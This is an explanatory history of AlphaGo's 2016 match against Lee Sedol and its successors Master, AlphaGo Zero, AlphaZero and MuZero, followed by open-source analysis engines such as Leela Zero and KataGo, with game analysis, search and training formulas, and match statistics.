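A low probability delays a move in AlphaGo's search but does not rule it out. With the 2015 exploration constant of 5 and a probability of 0.0001, the bonus for an unvisited move is 0.0005 × √n, where n is the total number of visits to all moves from the position. Suppose the leading move has an average value of 0.1, equivalent to a 55 percent chance of winning, and an unvisited move starts at 0, an even chance. The bonus reaches 0.1 after 40,000 visits, which take AlphaGo less than a second, and the search then tries the unlikely move.

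After the first few visits the bonus nearly disappears, and the search returns to the move only if the positions that follow score well. The policy network had given the search almost no help in finding the shoulder hit. AlphaGo played it because the value network and the rollouts scored the resulting positions higher than those from other moves.

Commentators disagree about whether this famous move won the game. Hassabis calls it decisive because the stone was in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. Lee said after the game that he had never felt he was leading, according to *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016), a report in the American Go E-Journal. But An Younggil, a Korean 8 dan who also wrote for Go Game Guru, praised Lee's reply and thought control of the game changed several times afterwards. Regan argued from similar commentary that the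 move did not win the game by itself and that its main effect was psychological. He compared it to Deep Blue's effect on Kasparov, who by Regan's calculations played 200 rating points below his usual form against the machine. Lee also had to play the last quarter of the game in one-minute periods, and Yoo blamed the defeat on mistakes Lee made then.

AlphaGo's own evaluation apparently showed a steady advantage over that last phase, but Regan asked who besides AlphaGo could have checked it in 2016. Other engines later made such checks possible. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), an analysis with the open-source engine KataGo, shows that KataGo would make one other exchange first and then play the same shoulder hit. This is good evidence that the move was sound, but it doesn't show how much the move contributed to the win, since a sound move in a close position may change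 the chances very little.

### Game three

Redmond thought that Lee had abandoned his natural style in the first two games to look for a weakness in the program, and that he finally played his own game in the third. Lee opened with a large framework along the top and attacked hard when AlphaGo invaded it at move 12. The invading group lived, and Lee gained too little from the attack. An suggested that Lee's 31st move may already have lost the game.

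Near the end Lee started a complicated ko fight, in which a player must play elsewhere before retaking a disputed stone, and so looks for threats the opponent has to answer. No such fight had arisen in the first two games, and some players had wondered whether AlphaGo could handle one. At move 148, during the fight, AlphaGo played a large move elsewhere and still came out ahead. Lee resigned at move 176 and lost the match. An and Ormerod now called AlphaGo "simply stronger than any known human Go player".

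### Game four and move 78

The fourth game began with the same eleven moves as the second, with Lee again playing White. He used a strategy called amashi, taking territory along the edges and letting AlphaGo build a large area of influence at the top and in the centre, which he planned to invade later. Redmond told Garlock, the managing editor of the American Go E-Journal, that Lee had been trying this since the second game without success. It did not seem to be working this time either. Go Magic puts AlphaGo's lead in the middle of the game at about ten points, which is usually decisive between professionals.

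At move 78 Lee put a stone on the single empty point between two black stones near the centre, a move called a wedge. It exploited several small weaknesses in the black position at once. AlphaGo replied on the wrong point, Lee's trapped stones in the centre eventually escaped, and AlphaGo's position collapsed. Gu Li called the wedge a "divine move".

On the day of the game, the forum user apetresc (2016) asked in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* whether Lee's wedge would have worked against the best resistance. It probably would not have. AlphaGo played at K10, diagonally below the wedge, but the stronger answer was L10, directly below it, which threatens to capture the wedging stone at once. Kim Myungwan, a 9 dan who was commentating for the American Go Association, found no good continuation for White after L10, and the Chinese professional Zhang Dongyue reached the same conclusion.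 White also falls short in a line that An published later, although he had not seen L10 during the game. Another line that a forum member passed on leaves White behind but with enough territory to continue. Gu and Ke Jie were supposed to have found good continuations for White, but Solomon, a 5 dan amateur, checked their live commentaries and saw that neither had covered L10.

Analysis by stronger engines supports the sceptics' view of Lee's wedge at move 78. Go Magic reports that Black was still winning comfortably after it with correct play. Later analysis rates moves 37 and 78 differently, although DeepMind has often presented them as a pair, with the same 1 in 10,000 probability for each. KataGo rates AlphaGo's move 37 as almost exactly right, while Lee's move 78 was a losing move that AlphaGo failed to refute.

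Move 78, the wedge, was still a reasonable choice. Lee was already losing and may have had no sound winning move, and even professionals found the wedge hard to answer. The praise puzzled Lee. He had expected an easier way to profit in the centre, could not find one and feared another defeat. "Other than move 78, there was no other move," he said at the press conference, in a translation posted to apetresc's thread.

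Hassabis explained the failure on Twitter during the game. He wrote that the mistake came at move 79, but that AlphaGo only came to that "realisation" at about move 87 (WGBH, 2016). He then clarified that by such words he meant only the output of the value network, which was around 70 percent in AlphaGo's favour at move 79 and dropped sharply at move 87. For eight moves, the program was in serious trouble while its evaluation still showed a comfortable lead.

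Hassabis added in an interview that AlphaGo had put the chance of the wedge at under 1 in 10,000. One of the players who discussed the interview with Solomon inferred that the search had hardly explored the move beforehand, so AlphaGo had little stored analysis to use when Lee played it. This fits the selection formula, because even if the search looked at the wedge once or twice, the bonus was too small to make the search return to it unless the resulting positions looked good for White, and the value network did not evaluate them that way. Ormerod gave a similar account, in which a crucial line falls "off the search radar" because the search concentrates on more plausible moves.

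The low probability is a better explanation for why AlphaGo allowed the wedge than for why it replied wrongly. By move 79 the wedge was on the board, and AlphaGo took its usual minute or so to reply. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that more time would probably not have helped, because the evaluation stayed high for several more moves. The value network and the rollouts were evaluating the fight itself incorrectly, and the search could not reach far enough ahead to correct them.

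Once the estimate fell, AlphaGo played several very bad moves between moves 87 and 101, which threw away its remaining chances. Ormerod recognised them as typical of Monte Carlo programs. When every quiet move appears to lose, a program that maximises its chance of winning will favour a move that wins only if the opponent misses an obvious reply. Weak simulated players sometimes miss it, so the move looks slightly better in rollouts than solid defence. AlphaGo resigned after move 180, when its estimated chance of winning had dropped below 20 percent.

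### Game five

The players would normally have drawn lots for colours in the last game, but Lee asked to play Black and DeepMind agreed. He had won with White and believed that AlphaGo was stronger with White, so a win with Black would mean more.

Fan, Gu and Zhou (2016), in *Challenge Match*, a set of commentaries that DeepMind published in September of that year, give AlphaGo's win rate, its estimated probability of winning, at several points in this game:

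| After move | AlphaGo's win rate | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 56% | AlphaGo protected a corner after an early fight |
| 68 | over 70% | AlphaGo had lost one group but built a strong wall elsewhere |
| 80 | 76% | Lee had chosen safety for a group over running into the centre |
| 90 | 84% | Lee had failed to reduce AlphaGo's central area |
| 106 | 86% | AlphaGo secured another corner |
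| 144 | 92% | The endgame was near |

People watching saw a much closer game. Between moves 48 and 58 AlphaGo misplayed a fight and lost a group of stones. Redmond compared this with the mistake in game four and wondered whether the program had missed a standard capturing sequence that human players learn as a pattern. Hassabis called it a bad mistake. Fan and colleagues also call AlphaGo's choice foolish by the human standard of looking for the best move. But they found that its win rate had hardly changed, and that the dead stones later made possible a move on the other side of the board that would have failed without them.

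Fan thought Lee lost the game because he felt he was ahead and played safe. At move 79, Lee secured his group instead of extending into the centre. Fan believed Lee would have extended nine times out of ten. AlphaGo also recommended extending, which would have left the result uncertain.

The rest of game five supported AlphaGo's steady win-rate estimate. Lee tried to catch up through a very long endgame but remained a few points behind and resigned after move 280. The steady estimate alone does not prove that the program was right, since the value network had also shown about 70 percent in game four, just after AlphaGo's losing mistake.

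### Why AlphaGo gave up points when ahead

During the match, AlphaGo repeatedly made moves that lost points for no visible reason. Commentators took the best-known example, move 167 of game two, for a blunder that gave Lee a fighting chance, but AlphaGo went on to win. An wondered whether such a slack move should "more accurately be viewed as a declaration of victory".

AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. Given a choice between a move with an 80 percent chance of winning by 20 points and one with a 99 percent chance of winning by a point and a half, it would choose the second. Late in a won game, several moves may all have estimated win rates near 99 percent, including some that give up points. Tiny differences between the estimates, some of them only noise, then decide the move.

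A human player who is ahead also simplifies the position, but usually wants to keep a few points in reserve in case of a later mistake. AlphaGo's value network estimates the result assuming strong play follows, so extra points matter only if they make the win more certain. The narrow margins in some of the games are therefore a poor guide to how much stronger AlphaGo was. Later analysis engines estimate the score as well as the chance of winning.

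### How much a score of 4–1 proves

Five games are too few for a 4–1 score to show conclusively which player is stronger. If AlphaGo and Lee were equally strong and the games were independent, all 32 possible sequences of results would be equally likely. AlphaGo would win all five games in one of them and exactly four in five others, so it would do at least as well as it did in 6 of 32 cases, or about 19 percent of the time. Even a 5–0 result would happen about 3 percent of the time.

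The result also leaves AlphaGo's strength relative to Lee uncertain. The standard 95 percent interval for its chance of winning a game against him runs from about 28 percent to 99.5 percent, which corresponds to a range from 160 Elo points weaker than Lee to around 900 points stronger.

The assumption that the games were independent is also doubtful, because AlphaGo stayed the same throughout while Lee learned about it from game to game and spent the early ones partly testing it. According to Hassabis, Song Taegon, a Korean 9 dan, said after game four that Lee could now read AlphaGo better and that he expected a much closer fifth game. Fan and colleagues write that by the last day the fifth game seemed more important than the match result, because a second win might have meant that Lee had worked out how to beat the program. Lee lost, but one game could not settle whether he had.

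Professionals judged AlphaGo by its play as well as the score. It had survived Lee's attacks, handled a ko and won long endgames, which convinced An and Ormerod after three games. The statistical evidence came later. Around the turn of the year, a newer version, Master, won 60 games in a row online against top professionals, a run that equal players would produce about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. These wins show that AlphaGo had surpassed the best humans by then, but not how far ahead of Lee it was in March 2016, because Master was stronger than the version that played in Seoul.

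### Reactions

Google's figures for the size of the audience differ. Just after the match, it reported that tens of millions of people had watched the live streams in China and that a hashtag on the Chinese social network Weibo had received 200 million page views. Google has since reported, including in Hassabis's 2026 anniversary essay, that over 200 million people watched. The English broadcast of the first game averaged about 80,000 viewers. In Korea, sales of Go boards rose, and on 17 March the government announced that it would invest one trillion won, then about $863 million, in AI research over five years.

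The Korea Baduk Association, which governs professional Go in South Korea, gave AlphaGo an honorary 9 dan rank for its "sincere efforts" to master Go. Google describes this as the first time a computer player had received the highest certification. AlphaGo had not gone through the examinations and promotions by which human players reach that rank.

Many people compared the match with Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. According to Fortune's *Striking Back Against the Machine* (2016), a Reuters report, Google's executives said that Deep Blue had won by brute calculation, while AlphaGo approximated human intuition. Murray Campbell, who had helped build Deep Blue, stressed the similarities between the two matches. He called AlphaGo's win "the end of an era" and said that board games were more or less done and it was time to move on.

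DeepMind also planned to move beyond Go. Google's post after the match describes the match as a test of general methods and names climate change and disease diagnosis as eventual uses. The team still planned to spend the next few weeks studying the games, and Hassabis told reporters that the loss would help the team identify the program's weaknesses.

Professional players were more interested in what AlphaGo could do for them. Redmond said it could be "a huge study tool for us professionals" once they could use it at home. Song observed that people were reconsidering moves they had regarded as bad, and another Korean 9 dan, Kim Seongryong, felt his play had improved in a week. The September commentaries met some of this demand. The American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries* (2016) reported that they covered all five games and three that AlphaGo had played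 against itself, and included the program's assessments from the time of play. Players could study AlphaGo's judgment of positions DeepMind had chosen, but nobody outside the company could yet enter their own.

### Lee on the match

Lee's opinion of AlphaGo changed within days. He was surprised after the first game and "speechless" after the second. He later said that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities until move 37 changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." After the third game he apologised for his results and said that he had felt powerless, but he insisted that the defeat was his own and not mankind's. He said he would not trade his win in the fourth game for anything in the world.

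When Lee retired in 2019, he described AI as "an entity that cannot be defeated". He was milder in *8 years later* (Lee, 2024), an essay for Google's blog. He admits there that he took the match for a casual experiment, expected to win easily, and did not grasp how serious it was until it became public. He also writes that students can now learn far more by studying games played by AI, and that he is optimistic about the technology as long as people set clear principles for it.

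In March 2026 Hassabis's anniversary essay included a statement from Lee, by then an adjunct professor at the Korean university UNIST. Lee called AlphaGo a "roadmap from the future" that had shown people how the world was about to change. The two met again that April in Seoul, where Hassabis gave Lee a plaque of appreciation and named move 37 as the match's most incredible moment, according to The Korea Times' *DeepMind chief reunites with legendary Go player 10 years after historic match* (2026). Google published both of Lee's later statements and hosted the reunion, so Lee was unlikely to use these occasions to dwell on what he had lost through the match.

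## From AlphaGo to AlphaZero and out of competition, 2016 to 2018

After Seoul, DeepMind played AlphaGo against people in public twice more, in a series of online games around New Year 2017 and at a summit in China that May. It then retired the program. In the papers on its successors, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, every opponent was another program.

### Sixty games as Master

On 29 December 2016 an unknown account named Magister began beating professionals on the Go server Tygem. The account became Master the next day and moved to the FoxGo server on 1 January. By 4 January it had won all 60 of its games. It took so few breaks that many players suspected it was a program. Gu Li offered 100,000 yuan, about $14,400, to the first person to beat it. After the 59th win the players learned that the operator was Aja Huang, who had placed AlphaGo's stones in Seoul. Hassabis then confirmed that Master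 was a new version of AlphaGo.

The opponents included many of the best players in China, South Korea and Japan. Ke Jie, whom DeepMind had told in advance, lost three games, and the Korean 9 dan Park Junghwan lost five. Two games ended with a half-point margin. In two others, the operator entered a move the program had not chosen, and Master still won both.

If the games were independent, a 60–0 result implies with 95 percent confidence that AlphaGo's chance of winning each game was at least about 95 percent. That is a lead of at least 500 Elo points over this group of opponents, a much firmer conclusion than five games against Lee could support. It applies to fast games, though, since nearly all the opponents had 20 or 30 seconds a move. Nie Weiping, a veteran Chinese 9 dan, got a minute because of his age.

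DeepMind did not explain how Master worked until the AlphaGo Zero paper in October 2017. According to Silver and colleagues, Master already had AlphaGo Zero's network design, learning method and search, but it was first trained on human games and kept the hand-made input features and rollouts of AlphaGo Lee, the version that played Lee Sedol. Master ran on a single machine with 4 TPUs, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. DeepMind rated Master at 4,858, which is 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee, and put the difference at three handicap stones in games between the two programs.

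### Ke Jie in Wuzhen

The main event of the Future of Go Summit, held in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017, was a three-game match between Master and Ke, still the top-ranked player in the world. Each side had three hours per game, an hour more than in Seoul, and the prize was $1.5 million. AlphaGo won 3–0.

Ke opened the first game by placing a stone on the 3-3 point, on the third line from both edges of a corner. *AlphaGo's next move* (Hassabis and Silver, 2017), DeepMind's account of the summit, describes this as Ke playing AlphaGo at its own game, since the program often made early 3-3 moves and human players rarely did. Ke lost by half a point, the smallest possible margin, though AlphaGo was not designed to maximize its margin. About an hour into the second game, Hassabis tweeted that, by AlphaGo's evaluation, Ke was playing perfectly. Ke then lost ground on the lower side and resigned after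 move 155. He resigned the third game after move 209. *從擊敗棋王到攻克科學難題 DeepMind解密AI學習進化史* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, recalls that he wept near the end of that game and that he had earlier put his chances against AI at 60 to 70 percent, which would have been a bold estimate after his three defeats in the online series.

When Ke played Master, DeepMind already had a stronger program, AlphaGo Zero. Nature had received the paper on it on 7 April, more than six weeks before the first game. The match could show that Master beat the best human in slow games, but it had no bearing on the research DeepMind had just finished.

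Two other games at the summit had different aims. In one, five Chinese world champions consulted each other while playing against AlphaGo, and they lost. In the other, Gu Li and Lian Xiao each alternated moves with their own copy of AlphaGo as a partner. Gu's partner proposed resigning, but Gu refused, and they lost 22 moves later. Hassabis and Silver treat this paired format as an early sign of how people might use AI to find new ideas in complicated fields.

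### Retirement, and what the players got

On the last day of the match, DeepMind announced that AlphaGo would no longer play. It called the summit "the highest possible pinnacle for AlphaGo as a competitive program". It said the researchers would move on to general algorithms that might help scientists find cures for diseases, cut energy use or invent new materials.

This reason is believable, since DeepMind had described Go as a test of general methods from the start. There was also little left to learn from human opponents, because once a program wins every game against them, further games cannot show whether a change has improved it.

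SmartGo, a maker of Go software, objected that beating the best players did not make Go useless for research. Go gives a clear result and generates its own test data, whereas it is much harder to tell whether a new learning method has improved medical diagnosis or self-driving cars. SmartGo suggested making the program ten or a hundred times more efficient instead. DeepMind's practice was closer to SmartGo's advice than its announcement implied. It stopped playing human opponents but kept using Go to test learning methods for several more years.

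DeepMind left the players 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself at full-length time limits, publishing ten a day. Shi Yue, a world champion who saw some of them in Wuzhen, compared them to games from far in the future. DeepMind also promised a last paper and a teaching tool. It hoped other developers would use the paper to build strong programs, and they soon did. The teaching tool, it said, was among the most common requests of the week.

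The tool appeared in December 2017 and used Master to give win rates for about 6,000 openings taken from 230,000 human games. Players could look up AlphaGo's evaluation of a standard opening, but they could not enter positions from their own games, which is what Redmond and others had asked for in 2016.

DeepMind's departure from competition is mixed evidence for the supposed shift to analysis. The company stopped trying to beat people and gave players something to study. But it released the analysis as the team was moving to other work, and science replaced competition as the company's aim.

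### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from its own, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and trained without human games.

It has one neural network where AlphaGo had two. The inputs are the stones now on the board, their arrangement over the last few moves, and whose turn it is. The history is necessary because ko makes some moves illegal depending on earlier positions. The first AlphaGo's hand-made inputs are gone. The network has two outputs:

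(p, v) = f(s)

Here s is the position, p lists a probability for each move, and v is a number between −1 and +1 that predicts the result for the player to move. So p does the job of the policy network, and v does the job of the value network.

The search picks its path by the same rule as before. When it reaches a new position, it runs the network once and plays no rollouts. It uses v to update the average values of the moves that led to the position, and p to set the first bonuses for the moves available from there.

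Training repeats four steps, which run in parallel on different machines:

1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, with 1,600 simulations for every move. That takes about 0.4 seconds a move.
2. For each position, the program stores the share of visits that the search gave to each move, called π, and the eventual result of the game for the player to move, z, which is +1 or −1.
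3. The training process adjusts a copy of the network on batches of 2,048 positions, drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games.
4. After every 1,000 adjustments the new network plays 400 games against the best one, and replaces it if it wins more than 55 percent.

The adjustments in step 3 make the following number, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

- **(z − v)²** is the error in predicting the result. If the network put v at 0.2 and the player went on to win, this term is 0.64. If the player lost, it is 1.44.
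- **−Σ π(a) log p(a)** compares the network's probabilities with the search's visits, summed over all moves a. It is smallest when the two are equal.
- **c‖θ‖²** adds up the squares of all the weights θ and multiplies the sum by a small constant c, 0.0001. It discourages large weights and so makes overfitting less likely.

The second term, which is the new idea, trains the network to match the search. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search then visits them 400, 1,000 and 200 times. The targets π are 0.25, 0.625 and 0.125. The term is about 1.13 with the original probabilities and falls to 0.90 if the network learns to match the search. Next time, the network will favour the second move immediately, and the search can use its 1,600 simulations to look further ahead.

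This works, as retraining AlphaGo Lee's value network did, because the search plays better than the network alone. In the final ratings, the network playing its most probable move without search reached 3,055 points, a little below the version that beat Fan Hui. With search, it reached 5,185. Training moves part of that advantage into the network, which makes the next search stronger. The first AlphaGo's self-play training treated all of a player's moves in a game alike, whereas AlphaGo Zero's training has a separate target for each move.

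A program that learns only from its own games could keep playing the same moves and stop trying alternatives. To prevent this, AlphaGo Zero chooses each of the first 30 moves of a training game at random, with probability proportional to how often its search visited each move. At the start of each search, it also replaces a quarter of each move's probability with random noise, so that moves to which the network gives a very low probability still have some chance of being searched. AlphaGo's trouble in the fourth game against Lee had begun with such a move.

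The program still used some human knowledge. Silver and colleagues list the rules, the scoring method, the grid shape of the network's input and the fact that a Go position is equivalent in all eight orientations. They even dropped the ban on filling one's own eyes, which all earlier programs had needed.

### What AlphaGo Zero achieved without human games

DeepMind trained the program twice:

| | First run | Second run |
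|---|---|---|
| Length | About 3 days | About 40 days |
| Games of self-play | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Residual blocks in the network | 20 | 40 |
| Opponent afterwards | AlphaGo Lee | Master |
| Result | 100–0 | 89–11 |

A residual block is a group of layers whose output the network adds to the block's input, which makes very deep networks easier to train. The first program overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. In the 100-game match, AlphaGo Zero played the exact version that had beaten Lee Sedol, with the same two-hour time limits as in Seoul. AlphaGo Zero ran on 4 TPUs and its opponent on 48.

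The program's training resembled a human student's in some ways. After three hours it played greedily to capture stones, as beginners do. By 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory, influence and the survival of groups. It found several of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, called joseki, and later abandoned some of them for previously unknown variations. But it learned ladders only late in training, though they are among the first things people learn.

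The program gained less from ignoring human games than the 100–0 score suggests. When the team trained four network designs on the same set of games, residual blocks added over 600 Elo points and merging the two networks added around 600 more. Both gains came from the network's design rather than the source of the training games. The match with Master does not isolate the effect of ignoring human games either, because Master also had hand-made features and rollouts.

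A better comparison is with a network of the same design that the team trained to imitate the human players on KGS. It predicted human moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. This shows that imitation alone leads to weaker play, but not that a program ends up worse if it starts with human games and continues with self-play. Master was trained that way and was far stronger than any person. AlphaGo Zero did establish that human games are unnecessary, which matters most for problems where no expert records exist.

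### AlphaZero and the argument with Stockfish

In December 2017, Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). They called the program AlphaZero and trained a separate copy for each game.

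Most of the changes in AlphaZero were removals. It does not use rotations and reflections, because rotating or reflecting a chess position changes it. It predicts an average result instead of a chance of winning, because chess games can be drawn. Training continually updates a single network, with no 400-game test before a new version takes over. The settings are the same for all three games, except for the amount of random noise.

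Chess was in one respect a harder test of generality than Go. This kind of network detects local patterns that mean the same anywhere on the board, which suits Go. Chess suits it less well because a pawn has special moves on certain ranks and a queen can cross the whole board at once. The leading chess engines also had decades of work behind them. Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, combined an evaluation formula based on human knowledge with alpha-beta search, a form of minimax that skips any branch that provably cannot change the choice of move.

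AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, and Elmo, the leading shogi engine, after less than two. These times sound shorter than they are. DeepMind generated the games on 5,000 TPUs, so four hours correspond to more than two years on one chip. Each trained program then played 100 games at one minute a move:

| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
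| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits it as the first program to show that a general method could also be strong.

Chess programmers objected to the conditions. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called the result "not particularly meaningful" in a comment to Chess.com, which a forum user reposted (Pineta, in *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*). The version of Stockfish used was a year old and ran on more search threads than anyone had properly tested. Stockfish also normally decides when to spend more time on a move, and a fixed minute per move made that ability useless. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) adds that nearly all competitions, for people and for programs, give each side a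 total time to divide among its moves.

Another complaint was that DeepMind gave Stockfish only one gigabyte for its hash table, the memory where a chess engine keeps positions it has already examined. In the forum thread *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong*, a participant calculated that at 70 million positions per second and 10 bytes each, Stockfish would overwrite this memory about once a second. The participant was replying to someone who doubted that more memory would help, and neither had measured the effect.

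DeepMind's full paper, published a year later, answered most of these objections. chess24 reported that the new match had 1,000 games, with three hours per player plus 15 seconds a move, and that Stockfish used the same configuration as in the computer championship. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. It also beat Stockfish when Stockfish had a book of prepared openings, and it beat a newer version.

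The later, longer match is consistent with the critics' claim that the first match exaggerated AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish. AlphaZero's score of 64 percent in 2017 corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points, and its 57 percent in the longer match corresponds to about 52. AlphaZero still won, so any critics who thought fair conditions would reverse the result were wrong. There is no obvious way to give the two programs equal hardware, because AlphaZero ran on TPUs and Stockfish on ordinary processors.

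The claim that AlphaZero was superhuman was based on its wins against programs that had beaten people. How it would do against a grandmaster was not at issue, because chess engines had been stronger than any human player for years, and by 2017 the same was true of Go programs.

### MuZero

AlphaZero still needs the rules of the game, because its search must know which position follows each move. MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, learns a substitute for them. It has three learned parts:

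- The first turns the current position into a list of numbers.
- The second takes such a list and a possible move, and predicts the list for the next position, together with any points gained on the way.
- The third takes a list and produces move probabilities and a value, as AlphaGo Zero's network does.

After the first step, the search runs entirely on these lists. Training compares the model's predictions for several moves ahead with the visit counts, points and final result from the recorded game. The lists don't have to resemble a board, so the model needs to keep only what helps it choose moves. MuZero still receives some information about the rules, because the game provides the legal moves in the current position and the winner.

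This made the method usable where the rules are unknown or hard to write down. In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, notes from her reinforcement learning course at Cornell, Sarah Dean (2026) mentions Atari video games and two practical uses. She reports improvements of about 4 percent each in controlling data rates for YouTube's video compression and in allocating memory on chips.

### Which scientific programs descend from AlphaGo

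Science had been DeepMind's other declared aim since the retirement. In October 2017 Silver and Hassabis named protein folding, energy use and new materials as problems for "similar techniques". In his anniversary essay of March 2026 Hassabis presents the years since then as a success for that plan. Dean's list of descendants, from November 2026, is shorter:

| System | Task | Hassabis | Dean |
|---|---|---|---|
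| AlphaFold | Predicting the shapes of proteins | First problem tackled after AlphaGo showed what AI could do | Not inherited |
| AlphaProof | Proving mathematical statements | Most direct descendant | Descendant |
| AlphaTensor | Finding faster ways to multiply matrices | Not mentioned | Descendant |
| AlphaEvolve | Improving computer code | Applies AlphaGo's approach | Not inherited |

Their disagreement depends on what counts as inheritance. By the time of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's method combined a network that proposes moves and judges positions, a search that uses those proposals and judgments, and training on the results of the search. AlphaTensor and AlphaProof fit this description closely. AlphaTensor treats matrix multiplication as a single-player game in which each move is one step of a calculation and fewer steps earn a better score. In AlphaProof, the moves are steps in a proof, and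 a proof checker verifies whether the proof is complete.

AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version that made the breakthrough, learned mainly from protein structures that laboratories had determined by experiment. Unlike AlphaZero, it does not play games against itself or search through a tree of moves. Popular accounts often get this wrong. 吳's article, for example, credits the logic of self-play with producing AlphaFold.

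In his essay, Hassabis is more careful about AlphaFold than that. He writes that AlphaGo showed the potential of AI for such problems, and that he knew after Seoul that the technology was ready. This is a claim about confidence and priorities, which he is well placed to make as head of the company. AlphaFold is clearly important. DeepMind has published structures for 200 million proteins, and more than 3 million researchers use the database. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work, but the prize is not evidence that AlphaGo's algorithm works outside games.

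AlphaEvolve is harder to classify. Language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. Hassabis compares this to AlphaGo's search for the best move, and both systems do use a learned model to suggest candidates and an automatic score to choose among them. But AlphaEvolve lacks the loop that distinguished AlphaGo Zero, in which the network trains on what its own search finds, so Dean's shorter list is better on the question of method.

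## Open-source engines built for analysing games, since 2017

In *Derived Metrics for the Game of Go*, Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020) wrote that after AlphaGo the focus moved from creating a superhuman player to developing tools that help people understand the game, and that "the main usage of superhuman AIs is game analysis." Attila Egri-Nagy works at a Japanese university and Antti Törmänen at the Nihon Ki-in, a Japanese Go association. *The cost of passing* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2022) adds that AlphaGo's win changed the goals of AI research projects, but that building stronger engines is still worthwhile because nobody has solved Go.

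They give no figures on how people use engines. Their evidence is the open-source Go programs that other developers wrote after AlphaGo, so it supports a claim about those programs better than one about AI research in general.

Players could not use AlphaGo as a study tool because DeepMind never released its code. They had its published games, but the game records listed only the moves, not the alternatives the program examined, how it rated them, or how it would have answered a different reply. In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) treat this as the main difference between AlphaGo and the open-source programs available from October 2017. They write that AlphaGo showed only its actions, while the later programs also showed their evaluations and the variations they expected. This slightly overstates the difference, since DeepMind did publish some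 win rates in its commentaries and its opening tool, though only for positions it had chosen.

### Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and Lizzie

Leela Zero, a project led by the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto, copied the method in DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero paper. Volunteers supplied the computing power by running self-play games on their own machines over several years. Facebook had more hardware and, according to Wu (2019) in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained its own version, ELF OpenGo, on 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for about two weeks, the equivalent of 74 years on one GPU. The two projects' networks were compatible, so Leela Zero users could load Facebook's network into their engine.

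Analysing a position takes only one search, which requires far less computation than the millions of games needed for training. In Wu's tests, ELF OpenGo ran 16,000 simulations in nine seconds on a single data-centre GPU. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen pointed out that by 2020 an ordinary gaming PC was enough for superhuman play and analysis.

These engines run from a command line, so most players also need a program that draws the board. Lizzie did this for Leela Zero, and its developers later adapted it to other engines. It shows the engine's candidate moves and a graph of the win rate, and it can save the analysis with the game record.

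Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo replicated DeepMind's work, and both became useful for study without a new algorithm. Lizzie displayed the numbers that the search already produced. The main changes at this stage were in who could run the programs and what they used them for.

### What KataGo predicts

KataGo, released in 2019, changed the engine itself. David Wu, an amateur dan player, created it while working at the trading firm Jane Street, which supplied the computing power. Like AlphaGo Zero, it learns from its own games, and one network predicts both good moves and the winner. Wu added two predictions about the end of the game:

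- **Ownership.** For each point on the board, the network predicts which player will own it.
- **Score.** The network gives a probability to every possible final margin.

Wu's reason for adding them was to speed up training. A game produces only one result, win or loss, and when a player loses because the network misjudged one corner, the result does not show which corner it was. Ownership does, because the error is large at exactly the points the network got wrong. For each game position, training reduces

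ownership loss = −w × Σ o(l,p) log ô(l,p)

where the sum runs over every point l and both players p. Here o is 1 if the player ended up owning the point, 0 if not and 0.5 if the players shared it, ô is the network's prediction, and w is a small weight.

The score prediction has two penalties. One depends only on the probability the network gave to the exact margin. The other compares cumulative probabilities, so it is larger when the prediction is further from the actual margin. If Black wins by 3 points and the network was certain Black would win by 4, this second penalty is 1 before weighting. If the network was certain Black would win by 13, the penalty is 10.

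CGI, an earlier program, had predicted ownership and scores after training on existing games. Wu believed KataGo was the first published program to do so in self-play, although Golaxy, a Chinese engine with unpublished methods, also seemed to predict scores.

Unlike AlphaGo, KataGo takes komi as an input and trains with different values of it. Its training games also vary in rules and board size, from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19. One network can therefore analyse handicap games, games under other rules and beginners' games on small boards. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen call engines with variable komi and score estimates the "second generation".

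Interfaces can display KataGo's ownership prediction as a map of likely territory, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) explains that the prediction has no role in choosing moves. The search instead rates moves by a combination of win rate and score, which discourages the point-losing moves that AlphaGo made when ahead but does not eliminate them.

The estimates of territory and score that players now find most useful in KataGo began partly as a training technique. The engine was also explicitly intended to be useful to players and developers, according to its project page, which lists these estimates among its features.

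### How KataGo cut the cost of training

In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explained why one developer could improve so much on DeepMind's method. DeepMind had deliberately kept AlphaZero simple to show how well a general method worked, which left many easy improvements for others. Besides the new predictions, Wu made five main changes.

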